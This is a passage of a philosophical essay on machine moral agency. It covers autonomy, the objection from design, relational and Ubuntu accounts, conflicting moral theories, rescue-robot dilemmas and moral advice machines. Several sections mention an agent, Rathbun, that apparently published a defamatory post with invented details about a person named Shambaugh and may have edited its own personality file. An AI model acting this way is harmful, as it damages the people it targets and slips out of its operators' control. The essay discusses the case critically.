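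### Where the argument could fail

The second premise looks like the weakest. A gambler who bets on red because black has come up six times in a row is reasoning badly, but his reasoning still explains the bet. Reasons may have to be intelligible to explain what someone did, but Hooker needs the much stronger claim that they must remain consistent when everyone acts on them. A burglar who wants money and sees an empty house has reasons that anyone can understand. Hooker accepts that the burglar is not exercising agency, but most people would probably rather reject the premise.

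The argument for the principle of autonomy also has a problem. According to Hooker, anyone who overrides another person for certain reasons endorses being overridden by someone with the same reasons, and so decides not to do what she has decided to do. But a chess player can grant that her opponent has equally good reason to try to win without intending to lose. A ruthless machine could likewise, without obvious contradiction, accept that every agent has reason to seize what it needs, expect the others to try, and plan to act before they do.

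The results also depend on how one describes the plan. Suppose the robot plans to lie about the oven if its owner is called Ingrid and is leaving for Oslo on a Tuesday. Hardly any other robot would have those reasons, so the lie would still work. Hooker could fairly reply that Ingrid's name isn't among the reasons, since the robot would lie to any other owner in the same position. But then someone has to find out the robot's actual reasons. Hooker thinks people can learn to read a machine's motives as they read each other's, which seems optimistic when a machine can produce a fluent justification for almost anything.

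Even if all of Hooker's premises are true, his conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds, because if a machine turns on its owner, he can say that it wasn't truly autonomous. Similarly, even if a real friend never betrays anyone, knowing this doesn't help people choose their friends. Hooker writes that an ethical machine would not reprogram itself to get round ethics, because doing so would be unethical. But this holds only while the machine remains autonomous, and he admits that some machines, like some children, will turn out to be "clever scoundrels".

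### The objection from design

Hooker thinks designers could give an autonomous machine any culture, personality or goals they liked, as long as the goals were ethical. The machine would still be autonomous, he says, because "nature and society do the same to us". He would rather drop the notion of responsibility, so he does not conclude that the machine would deserve blame. Most philosophers keep the notion and treat autonomy as a condition for responsibility, and some of them think being designed rules out both.

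Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, compares machines to companies, which people blame even though no company is conscious. A company seems responsible for dumping waste in a river if it controls what it does, aims to dump the waste, and knows the harm this will cause. A machine could have aims and knowledge in much the same way as a company, but Courtenage thinks it cannot have the right kind of control.

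Suppose a man secretly ensures that everything a woman can do will hurt her neighbour. If she picks one of these options because she really wants to, she may still be responsible. Now suppose he instead secretly changes her beliefs and desires so that she wants only to hurt the neighbour. She does what she wants and nothing stops her, but she is not responsible. The philosopher Robert Kane calls this second kind of manipulation *covert nonconstraining control*. Courtenage argues that every machine is controlled in this way, because its makers want an assurance that it will pursue their goal and so have to decide what it wants and how it chooses. Companies avoid the problem because their members have wills that the founders did not design.

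Courtenage argues that randomness would not make the machine free. Someone who decides by rolling a die has chosen to rely on the die, whereas a machine's designers make that choice for it. The ability to rewrite its own code would not free the machine either, because it would have to judge its old design by standards that came from that design.

The argument about rewriting proves too much, because if standards that came from a starting point can never free anyone from it, then people don't govern themselves either. Even a woman who rejects her parents' religion does so with powers of judgement that she developed in their house. Courtenage's argument depends on human free will being different, which the paper assumes. The paper also concedes that a "weak" design might leave enough freedom for responsibility, for example if the makers told a robot only to make people happy by being happy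 itself, and left it to learn how. Courtenage compares this to the way people can be free despite their teachers' influence, but doesn't say how weak the design must be.

### Does it matter where a mind came from?

People who reject the objection from design usually make Hooker's point that genes and upbringing shape humans too. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, uses examples from the philosopher Alfred Mele to explain that whether this reply works depends on whether responsibility has a historical condition. In one, Ann is a philosopher who loves working hard, while her colleague Beth has many other interests and works less. Their dean has scientists secretly give Ann's values to Beth, who then works as hard as Ann and wholeheartedly approves of it.

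On a *nonhistorical* account of autonomy, such as Harry Frankfurt's, Beth is now as autonomous as Ann, because autonomy depends only on how a person's desires, values and actions fit together at present. On a *historical* account, Beth is not autonomous, because of how she acquired her values.

If the nonhistorical account is right, the objection from design fails, since a machine with the right structure would be autonomous whoever built it. But the objection may still fail if history matters, because the scientists overrode values that Beth already had, whereas a new machine has no earlier values to override. Another of Mele's examples is closer to the case of a machine. Diana assembles a fertilised egg in a deterministic universe, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will do exactly what she wants thirty years later. The philosopher John Martin Fischer thinks history matters,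 and he excuses people who were manipulated as adults. But he thinks Ernie could be responsible, because Ernie's way of reasoning is his own.

Gudmunsen disagrees with Fischer about Ernie and looks for a condition that rules out Ernie's autonomy without ruling out everyone else's. Gudmunsen proposes that an agent isn't autonomous in doing something if another agent's action is the *causal source* of it, which is roughly the earlier cause that most reliably makes the difference to whether it happens. Diana's work is the causal source of everything Ernie does. Parents' actions are rarely the causal source of what their grown children do, because conceiving a child only starts genetic processes that the parents don't control, and upbringing is normally one influence among many. Someone indoctrinated by a cult from birth may fail the condition, which seems right.

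Gudmunsen thinks existing machines fail it too, but that a designed machine could in principle pass. Picking its desires at random probably wouldn't be enough, since the designer would still have written the list of options. Gudmunsen suggests having artificial agents evolve instead, so that what they do comes from evolutionary pressures rather than their makers' choices.

Gudmunsen accepts that Beth would be autonomous if she got Ann's values by passing through a freak electrical field, because no agent would have caused the change. But if Beth found out what had happened, she could complain that the values aren't hers, whether the scientists or the field had changed her. The scientists' involvement matters a great deal to whom she should be angry with, but it is less clear why it should affect whether she governs herself.

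The condition is also harder to apply to language models than Gudmunsen suggests. If Rathbun wrote its attack on Shambaugh without instruction, the possible sources of the attack include the operator, the developers of the models Rathbun ran on, and the many people whose writing those models learned from. Perhaps none of them made the most reliable difference. It would be strange if Rathbun counted as self-governing just because responsibility for its character was spread among so many people.

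### Reflexive autonomy

In *AI and the future of IR* (international relations), Erskine (2024) argues that a machine would need *reflexive autonomy* to be a moral agent, meaning that it could evaluate and revise the code its makers gave it, and act for reasons of its own. The Phalanx, a naval weapon that can find, track and fire at targets by itself, is autonomous only in what she calls a very weak sense. In 2024 she thought it uncontroversial that no existing system was a moral agent. She takes no side on whether a machine could ever become one.

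If the requirement is literally to revise one's code, the computer viruses that Courtenage mentions meet it, because they modify themselves to evade detection. Rathbun also meets it, because it could rewrite the personality file that shaped its behaviour. Humans do not, because they cannot rewrite their own neurons. But people can notice that they have been acting on a principle, decide that it is a bad one, and behave differently afterwards. So the important part of Erskine's requirement is evaluation. If Rathbun itself added "Don't stand down" to its file, we would want to know why, and whether it would have deleted the line after seeing what it led to.

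Erskine and Courtenage would probably disagree about a machine that passed such a test. Courtenage would still see its judgement as a product of the original design. Erskine also disagrees with Hooker about what people would owe the machine. She compares it to a company, which has duties but is owed nothing for its own sake because it can't suffer. Hooker thinks an autonomous robot's agency is enough by itself to oblige people not to scrap it.

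### Having purposes of one's own

Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, doubts that AI could meet even a generous standard of moral agency, and distinguishes two views of what an agent is. On the *mechanistic* view, an agent represents how things are, has goals, and intervenes when the two don't match. A language model plausibly qualifies, with goals that come from its training and the user's prompt. Dai thinks many AI researchers take this view for granted when they give models moral dilemmas and compare the answers with people's. The view makes ethics a matter of better information and calculation, so the ideal machine would simulate a perfectly ethical human, though no such human exists.

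Dai argues that such a system has too little control to be a moral agent, even on the mechanistic view, because writing that one action is better than another is not the same as taking the better action. That was a reasonable point about chatbots, but an agent with tools can write a verdict and then act on it. It still isn't obvious, as Dai also points out, what holding a model responsible would involve beyond changing it.

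The *volitional* view, which Dai takes from the philosopher Charles Taylor, requires an agent to judge its own motives. Someone might refuse to do something cowardly because she wants to be brave, not because of the consequences. Taylor calls this *strong evaluation*. In Constitutional AI, developers train a model partly on AI judgements about which answers better fit a written list of principles. Dai allows that this may be a version of strong evaluation, but says that the purpose behind it would still be derivative, because people wrote the list.

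Taylor also drew the distinction between original and derivative purposes. A computer is calculating a payroll only because somebody uses it for that. If someone else used the same program to work out the digits of pi, it would be doing that instead. People and animals have original purposes, which don't depend on a user.

The payroll example doesn't apply easily to today's agents. If nobody wanted an attack on Shambaugh, no user's purpose made it an attack. Dai's remaining argument is that people supplied the principles. This is the objection from design again, and people supply children with principles too. Dai also grants that nobody can verify or rule out strong evaluation in a machine, which should make anyone less confident that AI has no desire to be a particular kind of agent.

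Dai's practical proposal is to treat an AI system as the outcome of a political process, and to ask whose preferences went into it, how the developers combined them, and whether the people affected took part in a way that makes the result legitimate. These questions need answers whether or not machines govern themselves, just as parents can reasonably ask who wrote the school curriculum even though they expect their children to grow up thinking for themselves.

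### Does anyone govern themselves alone?

The objection from design is most persuasive to someone who thinks a free person's ends come from nobody else. Feminist philosophers have long doubted that such people exist. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, who edited the collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000), use the term for a family of views on which people's identities form through their relationships and through social conditions such as class, race and gender. They want to rethink autonomy rather than abandon it. People learn from others how to deliberate, and may stop trusting their own judgement if nobody else takes it seriously.

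If humans always depend on others to govern themselves, then a machine's dependence on its makers doesn't disqualify it from self-government. But relational theorists are suspicious of particular kinds of dependence. People can stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox who decides he doesn't want the grapes he can't reach. A woman whose family raised her to defer to her husband may sincerely approve of deferring. On some relational accounts, her approval isn't enough to make her autonomous, because oppressive norms produced it. Gudmunsen discusses hypothetical artificial servants designed to find their deepest fulfilment in attending to human needs. They would be perfectly content, but a relational theorist would have reason to distrust their contentment.

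Mackenzie later divided autonomy into three dimensions. *Self-determination* is having the freedom and opportunity to make important choices about one's life. *Self-governance* is having the skills to make and act on choices that express one's values. *Self-authorization* is regarding oneself as entitled to direct one's own life, which is difficult without recognition from others. Engineers might build the skills. The other two dimensions would require people to give a machine real options and treat its decisions as its own, which they can hardly do while its operator may delete it at any time. On this account, two identical machines could differ in autonomy because people treated them differently. The same is true of humans, since enslaving someone takes away her self-determination even if her powers of judgement stay the same.

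Ubuntu, an ethical tradition from sub-Saharan Africa, goes further in this direction. Its best-known maxim is that a person is a person through other persons. In *From Rationality to Relationality*, Mhlambi argues that AI's development has depended on a Western view of personhood as rationality. In Mhlambi's alternative, according to Wright's *Research summary* (2020), the effort to emphasise the relations between people marks someone as a person.

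Mhlambi's main concern is what AI does to humans. The Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), a notice of the paper, summarises its thesis as being that the harms of automated decision-making are violations of relational personhood. Tiribelli's *Decolonizing AI Ethics* (2023) also draws on Ubuntu, along with feminist work, to argue that the usual principle of respect for autonomy overlooks harms connected with the legacy of colonisation. According to the University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025), appeals to Ubuntu in AI ethics tend to affirm shared values without changing much, except on privacy, where they challenge the assumption that an individual's consent is enough to make data collection legitimate.

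Writers on Ubuntu disagree about whether a machine could itself become a person through others. *Artificial Selfhood and Communal Becoming*, a thesis from the University of the Witwatersrand, takes up the philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti's view that personhood is an achievement, "not given simply because one is born of human seed". On this view human birth isn't sufficient for personhood, but it could still be necessary, which would exclude machines. Wareham argues that an African account of personhood could admit AI even though it appears to be centred on humans.

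Naidoo (2026), in *Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa*, describes chatbots as simulating human social life without sharing in it. If that is right, their skill at conversation doesn't bring them closer to personhood. Friedman (2023) worries about the humans in these relationships. If we become "more human" through humane relations with each other, someone who spends her time with a humanoid robot and sees fewer people may lose something, whatever the robot is like.

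Relational accounts therefore make being designed less of an obstacle to a machine's autonomy, but they also require a kind of life with others that no test of capability can establish. Shambaugh thought teaching an agent was wasted effort because it would soon be gone. An agent that stayed with Matplotlib for years, remembered what its reviewers had taught it and helped newcomers in turn would be a much better candidate than Rathbun. Naidoo could still object that it was only simulating a colleague. The answer would depend on whether taking part in a relationship requires feeling anything about the other people in it.

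## Is there a consistent morality to build into a machine?

A machine needs principles to act ethically, and people must choose them if it doesn't govern itself. Spiegel (2024) argues in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* that moral philosophers have no consistent set of principles to offer, and asks how humans can build values into machines without a consistent theory of their own.

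### Three theories and their logics

Spiegel begins with the unresolved disagreement between the main ethical theories. Consequentialists judge acts by their results. Deontologists think people have duties and rights that hold even when breaking them would have better results. Virtue ethicists start from the character of a good person. According to Spiegel, every attempt to unify these approaches or mediate between them leads to contradictions, and engineers who try to program ethics face the same contradictions.

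Spiegel pairs each moral theory with a formal language that researchers have used to write down moral reasoning. She pairs deontology with deontic logic, which has symbols for "obligatory" and "permitted". Virtue ethics is paired with non-monotonic logics, which let a reasoner withdraw a conclusion on learning something new, as when someone who keeps her promises skips a lunch date to take an injured stranger to hospital. Consequentialism is paired with causal models and "action languages", which are used to work out what an act would lead to. Spiegel argues that each formalism captures too little of morality by itself, and that together they can contradict each other.

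The formalisms also have defects. In standard deontic logic, "you ought to post the letter" entails "you ought to post the letter or burn it", an oddity the philosopher Alf Ross pointed out in 1941. But Spiegel thinks the main problem is in ethics, so better logics wouldn't remove it.

Her pairing seems too neat. Deontologists also need causal models, since nobody can avoid killing people without knowing what kills them, and almost any moral theory can use rules with exceptions. Two companies can use the same spreadsheet program to make incompatible budgets, and the program doesn't cause the conflict. Likewise, if two formal systems give conflicting orders, it's probably because people wrote conflicting principles into them.

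Spiegel proposes a new "science of normativity", which she considers necessary for an ethics for AI without contradictions. She also expects new theories of normativity to depend on advances in AI, and she concedes that this may look circular. The circularity isn't necessarily a problem, because the AI that helps develop the theory needn't be the ethical machine that the theory is for. For example, a program could search a list of principles for contradictions without being ethical itself.

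But finding a contradiction doesn't show which principle to give up. Consistency is also easy to achieve, since a rule like "always do what the oldest person present wants" hardly ever contradicts itself. A science of normativity would need another test for its results, and there the circularity is harder to avoid. To trust an AI's choice between two consistent theories, people would already need some idea of what makes one better.

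### Five people and one

Spiegel illustrates the conflict with a rescue robot. A consequentialist would decide whom it should save by the number of lives. She says a deontologist would not, because everyone has a right to an equal chance of rescue, whatever the size of their group.

Suppose the tide is about to cover two rocks, with five strangers on one and a sixth on the other, and the robot has time to reach only one rock. It could follow any of these rules:

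| Rule | Chance for each of the five | Chance for the one | Average number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the larger group | 100% | 0% | 5 |
| Toss a fair coin | 50% | 50% | 3 |
| Hold a lottery weighted by group size | 83% | 17% | 4.3 |

If the robot flips a coin, it saves five people half the time and one person half the time, an average of 3 people. If it uses the lottery, it goes to the larger group five times in six, so it saves an average of 5/6 × 5 + 1/6 × 1, or about 4.3.

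Consequentialists normally back the first rule, because five deaths are worse than one. John Taurek denied this in a 1977 article, *Should the Numbers Count?* He argued that each person stands to lose one life, and nobody suffers five deaths. Taurek would toss the coin to show equal concern for all six. Jens Timmermann has defended a version of the lottery in which each of the six gets one ticket. If one of the five wins, the robot goes to that rock and saves the other four too. Everyone has the same chance of winning, but the five are more likely to be rescued because any of their tickets saves them all.

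So serious philosophers disagree about what the robot should do. But Spiegel is wrong to treat giving everyone an equal chance as the only deontological answer. T. M. Scanlon, who isn't a consequentialist, defends saving the five. With one person on each rock, their claims would balance. If four more people join one side and the robot still tosses a coin, each of the four can complain that it is deciding as it would if they weren't there.

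One can even argue for the first rule by appealing to everyone's equal interest in survival. Before anyone knows who will end up on which rock, each of the six has an 83% chance of living if the robot saves the larger group, 50% if it tosses a coin, and 72% if it holds the lottery. All six would have reason to choose the first rule. The argument is weaker when people can guess where they will be, as a lighthouse keeper who always works alone has much less reason to agree.

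None of these three rules contradicts itself. The robot would face a contradiction only if somebody ordered it to follow two of them at once. The designers lack a way to choose which rule it should follow.

### Asking the public

Designers could look for a consistent morality by polling the public. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, describes a website that asked visitors which of two groups a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. The website collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Overall, people preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

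The strength of these preferences varied by region. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster of countries that includes Japan and Indonesia. In a "Southern" cluster, which includes much of Latin America, people had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger one for sparing women. People in more individualistic countries cared more about the number of lives saved.

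Spiegel says the platform aims to find out how to program cars in line with the local culture, though she adds that the researchers don't necessarily want every observed preference applied. If a carmaker did apply them all, how much a pensioner's life counted would depend on which country the car was in. Visitors also tended to spare executives over homeless people, a preference few companies would want to publicise. In 2017, a German government commission had already ruled out choosing victims by personal features such as age or sex. A designer needs a moral view that doesn't come from the poll to decide which of the public's preferences to honour.

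The poll also offered only two outcomes in each scenario, so a respondent who agreed with Taurek could not choose to toss a coin. The visitors were volunteers, with young, educated men over-represented.

Even with a perfect sample, people's answers would depend on how the questions were worded. *Making Metaethics Work for AI* (Klincewicz and Frank, 2018) discusses an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain option. When the experimenters describe the same programmes in terms of deaths, so that either 400 people die for certain or there is a one-third chance that nobody dies, most people choose the gamble. A machine that learned from both sets of answers would pick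 up an inconsistency that did not come from any ethical theory.

### Acting well without a theory

Most people who behave well have no unified theory of ethics. A lifeboat crew can disagree about Taurek's claim that numbers alone give us no reason to save the larger group, and still almost always know what to do, because under all the theories they should answer the call and not leave someone behind out of dislike. Similarly, engineers can build sound bridges even though physicists have not yet unified gravity with quantum mechanics.

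Spiegel could answer that a crew can use its judgement, while a machine needs its rules in advance. She says that normative rules would have to be programmed in. Developers don't program language models this way; the models learn from huge numbers of examples. When developers also train a model on written principles, as in Constitutional AI, nobody has derived those principles from a single theory. Tests are needed to determine whether such models are morally competent, but developers have built them without a unified theory.

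Learning from examples still doesn't resolve the hard cases. A rescue robot may have to choose between saving five people and saving one. If its maker sells a thousand copies, they may all choose the same way, whereas a thousand human crews would make different mistakes.

There are also methods for acting without knowing which moral theory is right. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, treats doubt about ethics rather like doubt about the weather. Someone who thinks rain is only 30% likely may still take an umbrella, because getting soaked is much worse than carrying one. Similarly, the robot's designers could give each theory a probability and choose the act with the best weighted average score.

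Suppose the designers give consequentialism a 60% chance of being right and Taurek's view 40%. If consequentialism is right, saving the five is better than tossing a coin by two lives on average. If Taurek is right, giving the sixth person no chance is wrong to some degree, *w*, measured in lives. Saving the five then scores better if 0.6 × 2 is greater than 0.4 × *w*, that is, if *w* is less than 3. So the designers have to decide whether denying someone a chance is as bad as losing three lives. Neither theory includes a way to make that comparison, and Taurek would object to adding up lives at all.

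Where theories only rank the options, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest a kind of vote. Under each theory, an option scores one point for every option ranked below it, multiplied by the probability of that theory. Suppose the consequentialist theory has a probability of 60% and ranks saving the five first, the lottery second and the coin third, while Taurek's has 40% and ranks them in reverse. Saving the five then scores 1.2, the lottery 1 and the coin 0.8. This method doesn't need an exchange rate between the theories. The designers must still defend the 60%, and they may be unsure about the voting rule too. But they can act consistently without a consistent theory of all of ethics, which seems to be all that Spiegel's robot needs.

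### If there are no moral facts

Assigning probabilities to moral theories makes sense only if one of them could be true. J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that none is. His view, moral error theory, is that moral judgements are assertions of fact, but there are no moral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* (2007) compares the error theorist's attitude to morality with an atheist's attitude to religion.

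*Ethics Without Errors* (Dines, 2023) retells an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce that shows how arguments for error theories work. In some Polynesian cultures, something that is *tapu* has an uncleanness that spreads by touch and that ritual washing can remove. The first step is to establish that this uncleanness is essential to what "tapu" means. The second is to point out that nothing has it. It follows that nothing is tapu, even if some of the rules about tapu things are useful.

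Mackie thought that people who call cruelty wrong mean that it is wrong whatever anyone wants. He gave two main reasons for thinking that nothing is wrong in this sense. First, moral codes differ between societies, and he thought different ways of life explain this better than the idea that some societies perceive moral facts more clearly than others. Second, objective values would be very strange, since knowing about one would have to give a person a reason to act, regardless of what she wanted.

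The second argument is stronger, but it may apply too widely. "You ought to believe what the evidence supports" also seems to bind people regardless of what they want. If that kind of "ought" is acceptable, moral "oughts" may be no more strange. If it isn't, error theorists have trouble explaining why anyone ought to accept their theory.

If Mackie is right, a machine can still act on people's aims and the facts about how to achieve them. The Stanford entry points out that an error theorist can still deliberate, talk about what harms people's welfare, and despise the Nazis' actions as much as anyone. A harbour authority that wants as many people as possible to live can tell its robot to save the five without believing that the order matches a moral fact. Another authority might prefer the lottery. The error theorist can't say that either has got morality right, but both can have a robot that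 follows their standards, just as a chess program follows rules that don't rest on any fact of nature.

Dines thinks universal error theory is false because ethical thinking is indispensable in practice. That objection won't persuade someone who thinks useful beliefs can be false. But Dines also distinguishes universal error theories from local ones, which find an error in only part of ethics, and holds that many arguments for universal theories actually support local ones. A utilitarian, for example, may deny that there are any moral rights while still believing that suffering is bad. A local error would be less of a problem for machine ethics, because designers could drop one concept and keep the rest. Dines finds moral obligation the most obscure concept.

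### Anscombe on the moral "ought"

Anscombe (1958) also criticizes the concept of moral obligation in *Modern Moral Philosophy*. She recommends that people give up "moral obligation", "morally wrong" and the moral "ought", if this is psychologically possible. She does not object to the ordinary "ought", and gives the example that machinery ought to have oil because it runs badly without it.

The moral "ought" sounds like a verdict. Anscombe thinks a verdict makes sense only where there is a law and a judge, and that Jews, Stoics and Christians had both because they believed in a divine lawgiver. Later philosophers stopped relying on the lawgiver but kept the word and its solemn tone. She compares them to people who keep using the word "criminal" after abolishing and forgetting criminal law and the courts.

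Her history is open to dispute, particularly on what medieval Christian philosophers thought about obligation. Even if it is right, words often survive the beliefs that people once attached to them. Joyce gives the example of motion, which people used to think of as absolute. Physicists now treat it as relative, but nobody concludes that nothing moves. Witches are different, because magical powers were the whole point of calling someone a witch. Anscombe's argument requires the lawgiver to be as essential to "ought" as magic was to "witch". But atheists make promises and feel bound by them, which suggests that "ought" had some other point as well.

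Anscombe's proposal would still give a machine many standards to follow. She would have people replace "morally wrong" with more specific words such as "untruthful" and "unjust", and she says it would sometimes be clear at once whether they apply. People don't need a theory of obligation to see that a person who published Rathbun's post would have been untruthful, since it included invented details, or that slander is, as Anscombe holds, a kind of injustice.

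Anscombe does not offer a checklist for justice, though. A customer who orders potatoes and receives them with a bill normally owes the grocer money. But special circumstances can always change that, for instance if both were acting in a film, and Anscombe thinks nobody could list them all in advance. Whether a late payment is unjust depends on what is reasonable, which she says can be explained only by giving examples. This is a problem for anyone who wants to write justice down as a set of rules, but less of one for someone training a machine on cases.

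Spiegel illustrates the same difficulty with the "ethical governor", software that the roboticist Ron Arkin proposed to keep military robots within the laws of war. Those laws protect civilians unless they take part in the fighting, so the robot has to determine whether a man without a uniform is a farmer or a fighter before it can apply them. Even if its rules were perfectly consistent, the robot could mistake a farmer for a fighter and shoot him.

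Anscombe would ask whether it is unjust for the rescue robot to leave anyone behind. In a 1967 reply to Philippa Foot, she argued that a doctor who gives a scarce drug to one patient doesn't wrong the five others it could have saved. By the same reasoning, the robot could go to either rock without wronging anybody. Its designers would still have to pick a policy, but they needn't assume there is a single correct one.

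### Williams and the morality system

Bernard Williams's criticism, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), also centres on obligation. He distinguishes ethics, which is about how to live, from what he calls the morality system, a narrower outlook that he thinks dominates modern moral thought. In the morality system, obligations are inescapable, and only another obligation can outweigh them. People who fail to meet them deserve blame. Obligations can't ultimately conflict, so if two seem to, one of them isn't really an obligation.

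Williams thinks this distorts ordinary experience. Someone who misses a friend's wedding because he stopped to help at a car crash did the right thing, but he still owes his friend an apology, and it would be strange if he felt no regret. Williams had argued in a 1965 paper, *Ethical Consistency*, that moral conflicts are in this respect more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. If a person discovers that two of her beliefs contradict each other, she knows that at least one is false. If she wants to live in one city and also wants to live in another, she has to choose, but neither desire was a mistake.

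If Williams is right, good people don't have the ethics without contradictions that Spiegel demands. This affects what the robot has reason to do after it decides to save the five. If it treats the person on the second rock as no longer having a claim, it has no reason to do anything more for him. But if he still has a claim, the robot has a reason to radio for help and to come back if the tide is slow.

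The rest of Williams's account is harder to build into a machine. In his best-known example, a man can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If he stops to check that morality allows him to prefer her, Williams says, he has had "one thought too many". His reason for saving her comes from his marriage, not from a principle. A robot might learn to apply words such as "cruel", "loyal" and "brave", which both describe and evaluate conduct, but it has no marriage to give it such a reason. That is hardly a defect in a rescue robot, since few people would want it to favour anyone. It matters more when people ask a machine how to live, and some philosophers think certain dilemmas are for the person facing them to resolve.

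### Is morality a universal category?

Mackie, Anscombe and Williams disagree about what is wrong with morality, but each assumes that we can tell roughly which judgements are moral. Edouard Machery and Stephen Stich question that assumption. They ask what makes a judgement, correct or not, *moral* rather than merely legal, prudent or polite.

*The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality* (Stich, 2019) reviews decades of attempts to say what makes a rule a moral rule. Some philosophers proposed that it must apply to everyone alike, others that it must override all other rules, and others that breaking it must lead to guilt or reproach. No proposal won general agreement. The definition matters because the philosopher John Ladd had described a largely egoistic Navajo code of conduct, and if that code isn't a morality, then having a morality may not be a human universal.

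From the 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues asked children whether an act would still be wrong in another place, and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. By the age of four, most children thought hitting would still be wrong in both cases, but wearing pyjamas to school would not. Turiel concluded that children recognise a separate moral domain, which concerns harm, justice and rights.

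Machery and Stich's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a cross-cultural challenge to this conclusion. The anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues compared people in Chicago with orthodox Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India. The Indian participants thought it seriously wrong for a widow to eat fish two or three times a week, and their other answers suggested that they saw this as a moral matter. Turiel replied that they were still condemning harm, because they believed that fish would excite the widow's sexual appetite, that she might then have sex, and that her dead husband's spirit would suffer.

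Jonathan Haidt therefore asked people directly whether anyone was hurt in the cases he gave them. In one case, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. Poorer participants in both Brazil and the United States often treated such acts as moral offences even when they said nobody was harmed. But as Stich points out in *The Cognitive Science of Moral Judgment and the Tower of Babel Problem* (2024), the researchers had different tests for what counts as moral. Shweder asked whether the act was a sin and whether someone should stop or punish it. Turiel's group doesn't use those questions as tests, so the two sides may have been measuring different things and calling both "morality".

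Harmful acts don't always fit Turiel's pattern either. *Delineating the Moral Domain* (Machery, 2012) describes a study in which people judged a ship's officer who gives a drunken sailor five lashes. They judged this worse on a modern cargo ship than on a ship 300 years ago, when nearly everyone accepted whipping. In a follow-up, about 15% to 20% of participants judged acts such as whipping and torture differently depending on the period or on whether the acts were permitted. Some of them explained that torture might be useful, so they may not have regarded it as a mere convention. Machery replies that Turiel's view still predicted a different answer. That seems right, but a pattern that about four in five people follow may still be real.

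In 2012, Machery left open whether the moral domain is a cultural invention, but he has since argued that it is. Stich suspects that "moral judgement" covers several psychological kinds, in which case researchers may stop using the term. Sackris's *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction* surveys work that has led many others to doubt that moral judgement is a distinctive kind of judgement.

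A machine that follows particular norms has little need to know which of them are moral. A robot can refrain from hitting people without classifying the rule against hitting. A problem arises if its designers tell it to follow moral rules everywhere and conventions only where they are in force. Suppose a widow in Bhubaneswar asks a care robot for fish and her son objects. By Turiel's account, the son is making a moral judgement, because he believes a spirit will suffer. Classifying his judgement as moral doesn't settle whether the robot should serve the fish. The robot also needs to know whether to act on the son's belief about spirits and how much weight to give the widow's wishes.

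### The microscope and the food critic

Klincewicz and Frank argue that anyone who builds an AI to give moral advice has a problem whether or not moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks. *Moral realists* believe that they do, while *anti-realists*, who include error theorists, deny it.

A realist would want the AI to be a "moral microscope" that detects facts people have missed. But there is no agreed way to check its findings. If it tells a hospital to give a liver to the wrong patient, the hospital is worse off than without the advice. An anti-realist's adviser would be more like an automated food critic. Its opinions might be sophisticated, but users would have no reason to prefer them to their own. Klincewicz and Frank conclude that anti-realism is currently the less risky assumption, and that it makes the point of building the adviser unclear.

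The first half of the dilemma wrongly attributes the risk to moral realism. If a liver goes to the wrong patient, the patient who should have received it is harmed just as much whether or not the engineers were realists. Realism might make users more deferential, since people are less likely to dispute a measurement than a critic's judgment. But a realist can tell users that the machine is unreliable, and users may also defer too much to an adviser built by an anti-realist. Klincewicz and Frank themselves worry about medical boards that follow an AI whose advice rests on biases.

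It also isn't clear which part of the machine would be realist. Frank and Klincewicz (2016) pointed out in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems* that an AI that simulates human moral judgement is compatible with every position in this debate. A realist and an anti-realist could therefore release the same code and differ only in how they describe it.

An anti-realist might want more from advice than the second half allows. Klincewicz and Frank concede in a footnote that the AI could supply facts, such as the likely consequences of an act. It could also point out to a hospital board that its members approved a plan when told it would save 200 of 600 patients, but rejected the same plan when told that 400 would die. They need not believe in moral facts to be embarrassed by this inconsistency. People also take advice on matters of taste, for example from food critics,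 who usually have more experience of restaurants. Klincewicz and Frank's earlier paper also mentions views between the two extremes, such as constructivism, on which moral truths depend on what rational agents are committed to. A constructivist can think that some advice is better than other advice.

Klincewicz and Frank are right to worry that the adviser will preserve the values of its builders' time and place. They raise this as a problem for anti-realists, but realist engineers can also start only from the moral views of their own time. Installing the same adviser in every hospital would make those views harder to change, whether or not moral facts exist.

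In any case, the dilemma is about machines whose advice people can ignore, but many machines will have to act. When the tide comes in, the rescue robot will go to one rock or the other, or stay where it is and let all six people drown. An anti-realist who cares about those people has as much reason as a realist to decide beforehand what it should do.

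## Can a machine make a moral decision for someone else?

Some philosophers think that a person facing a dilemma shouldn't just do what a moral adviser tells her, even if everyone knew the adviser's answers were excellent. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) agrees and argues that the reasons for this also show that no machine can be ethical. He builds on the work of the philosopher Raimond Gaita.

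### Adam, Brian and Charles

Sparrow compares three people who take advice. The first is Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident and has left no instructions. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, Zack will probably live for another ten years in worse health. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who has spent much of his career arguing that people should do what is best for the greatest number, though he has often put his own family first. Adam loves him and doesn't know what to do. A friend tells him about a phone app, trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, that gives the same advice a panel of experts would. Adam enters the details, does what the app suggests and sleeps well.

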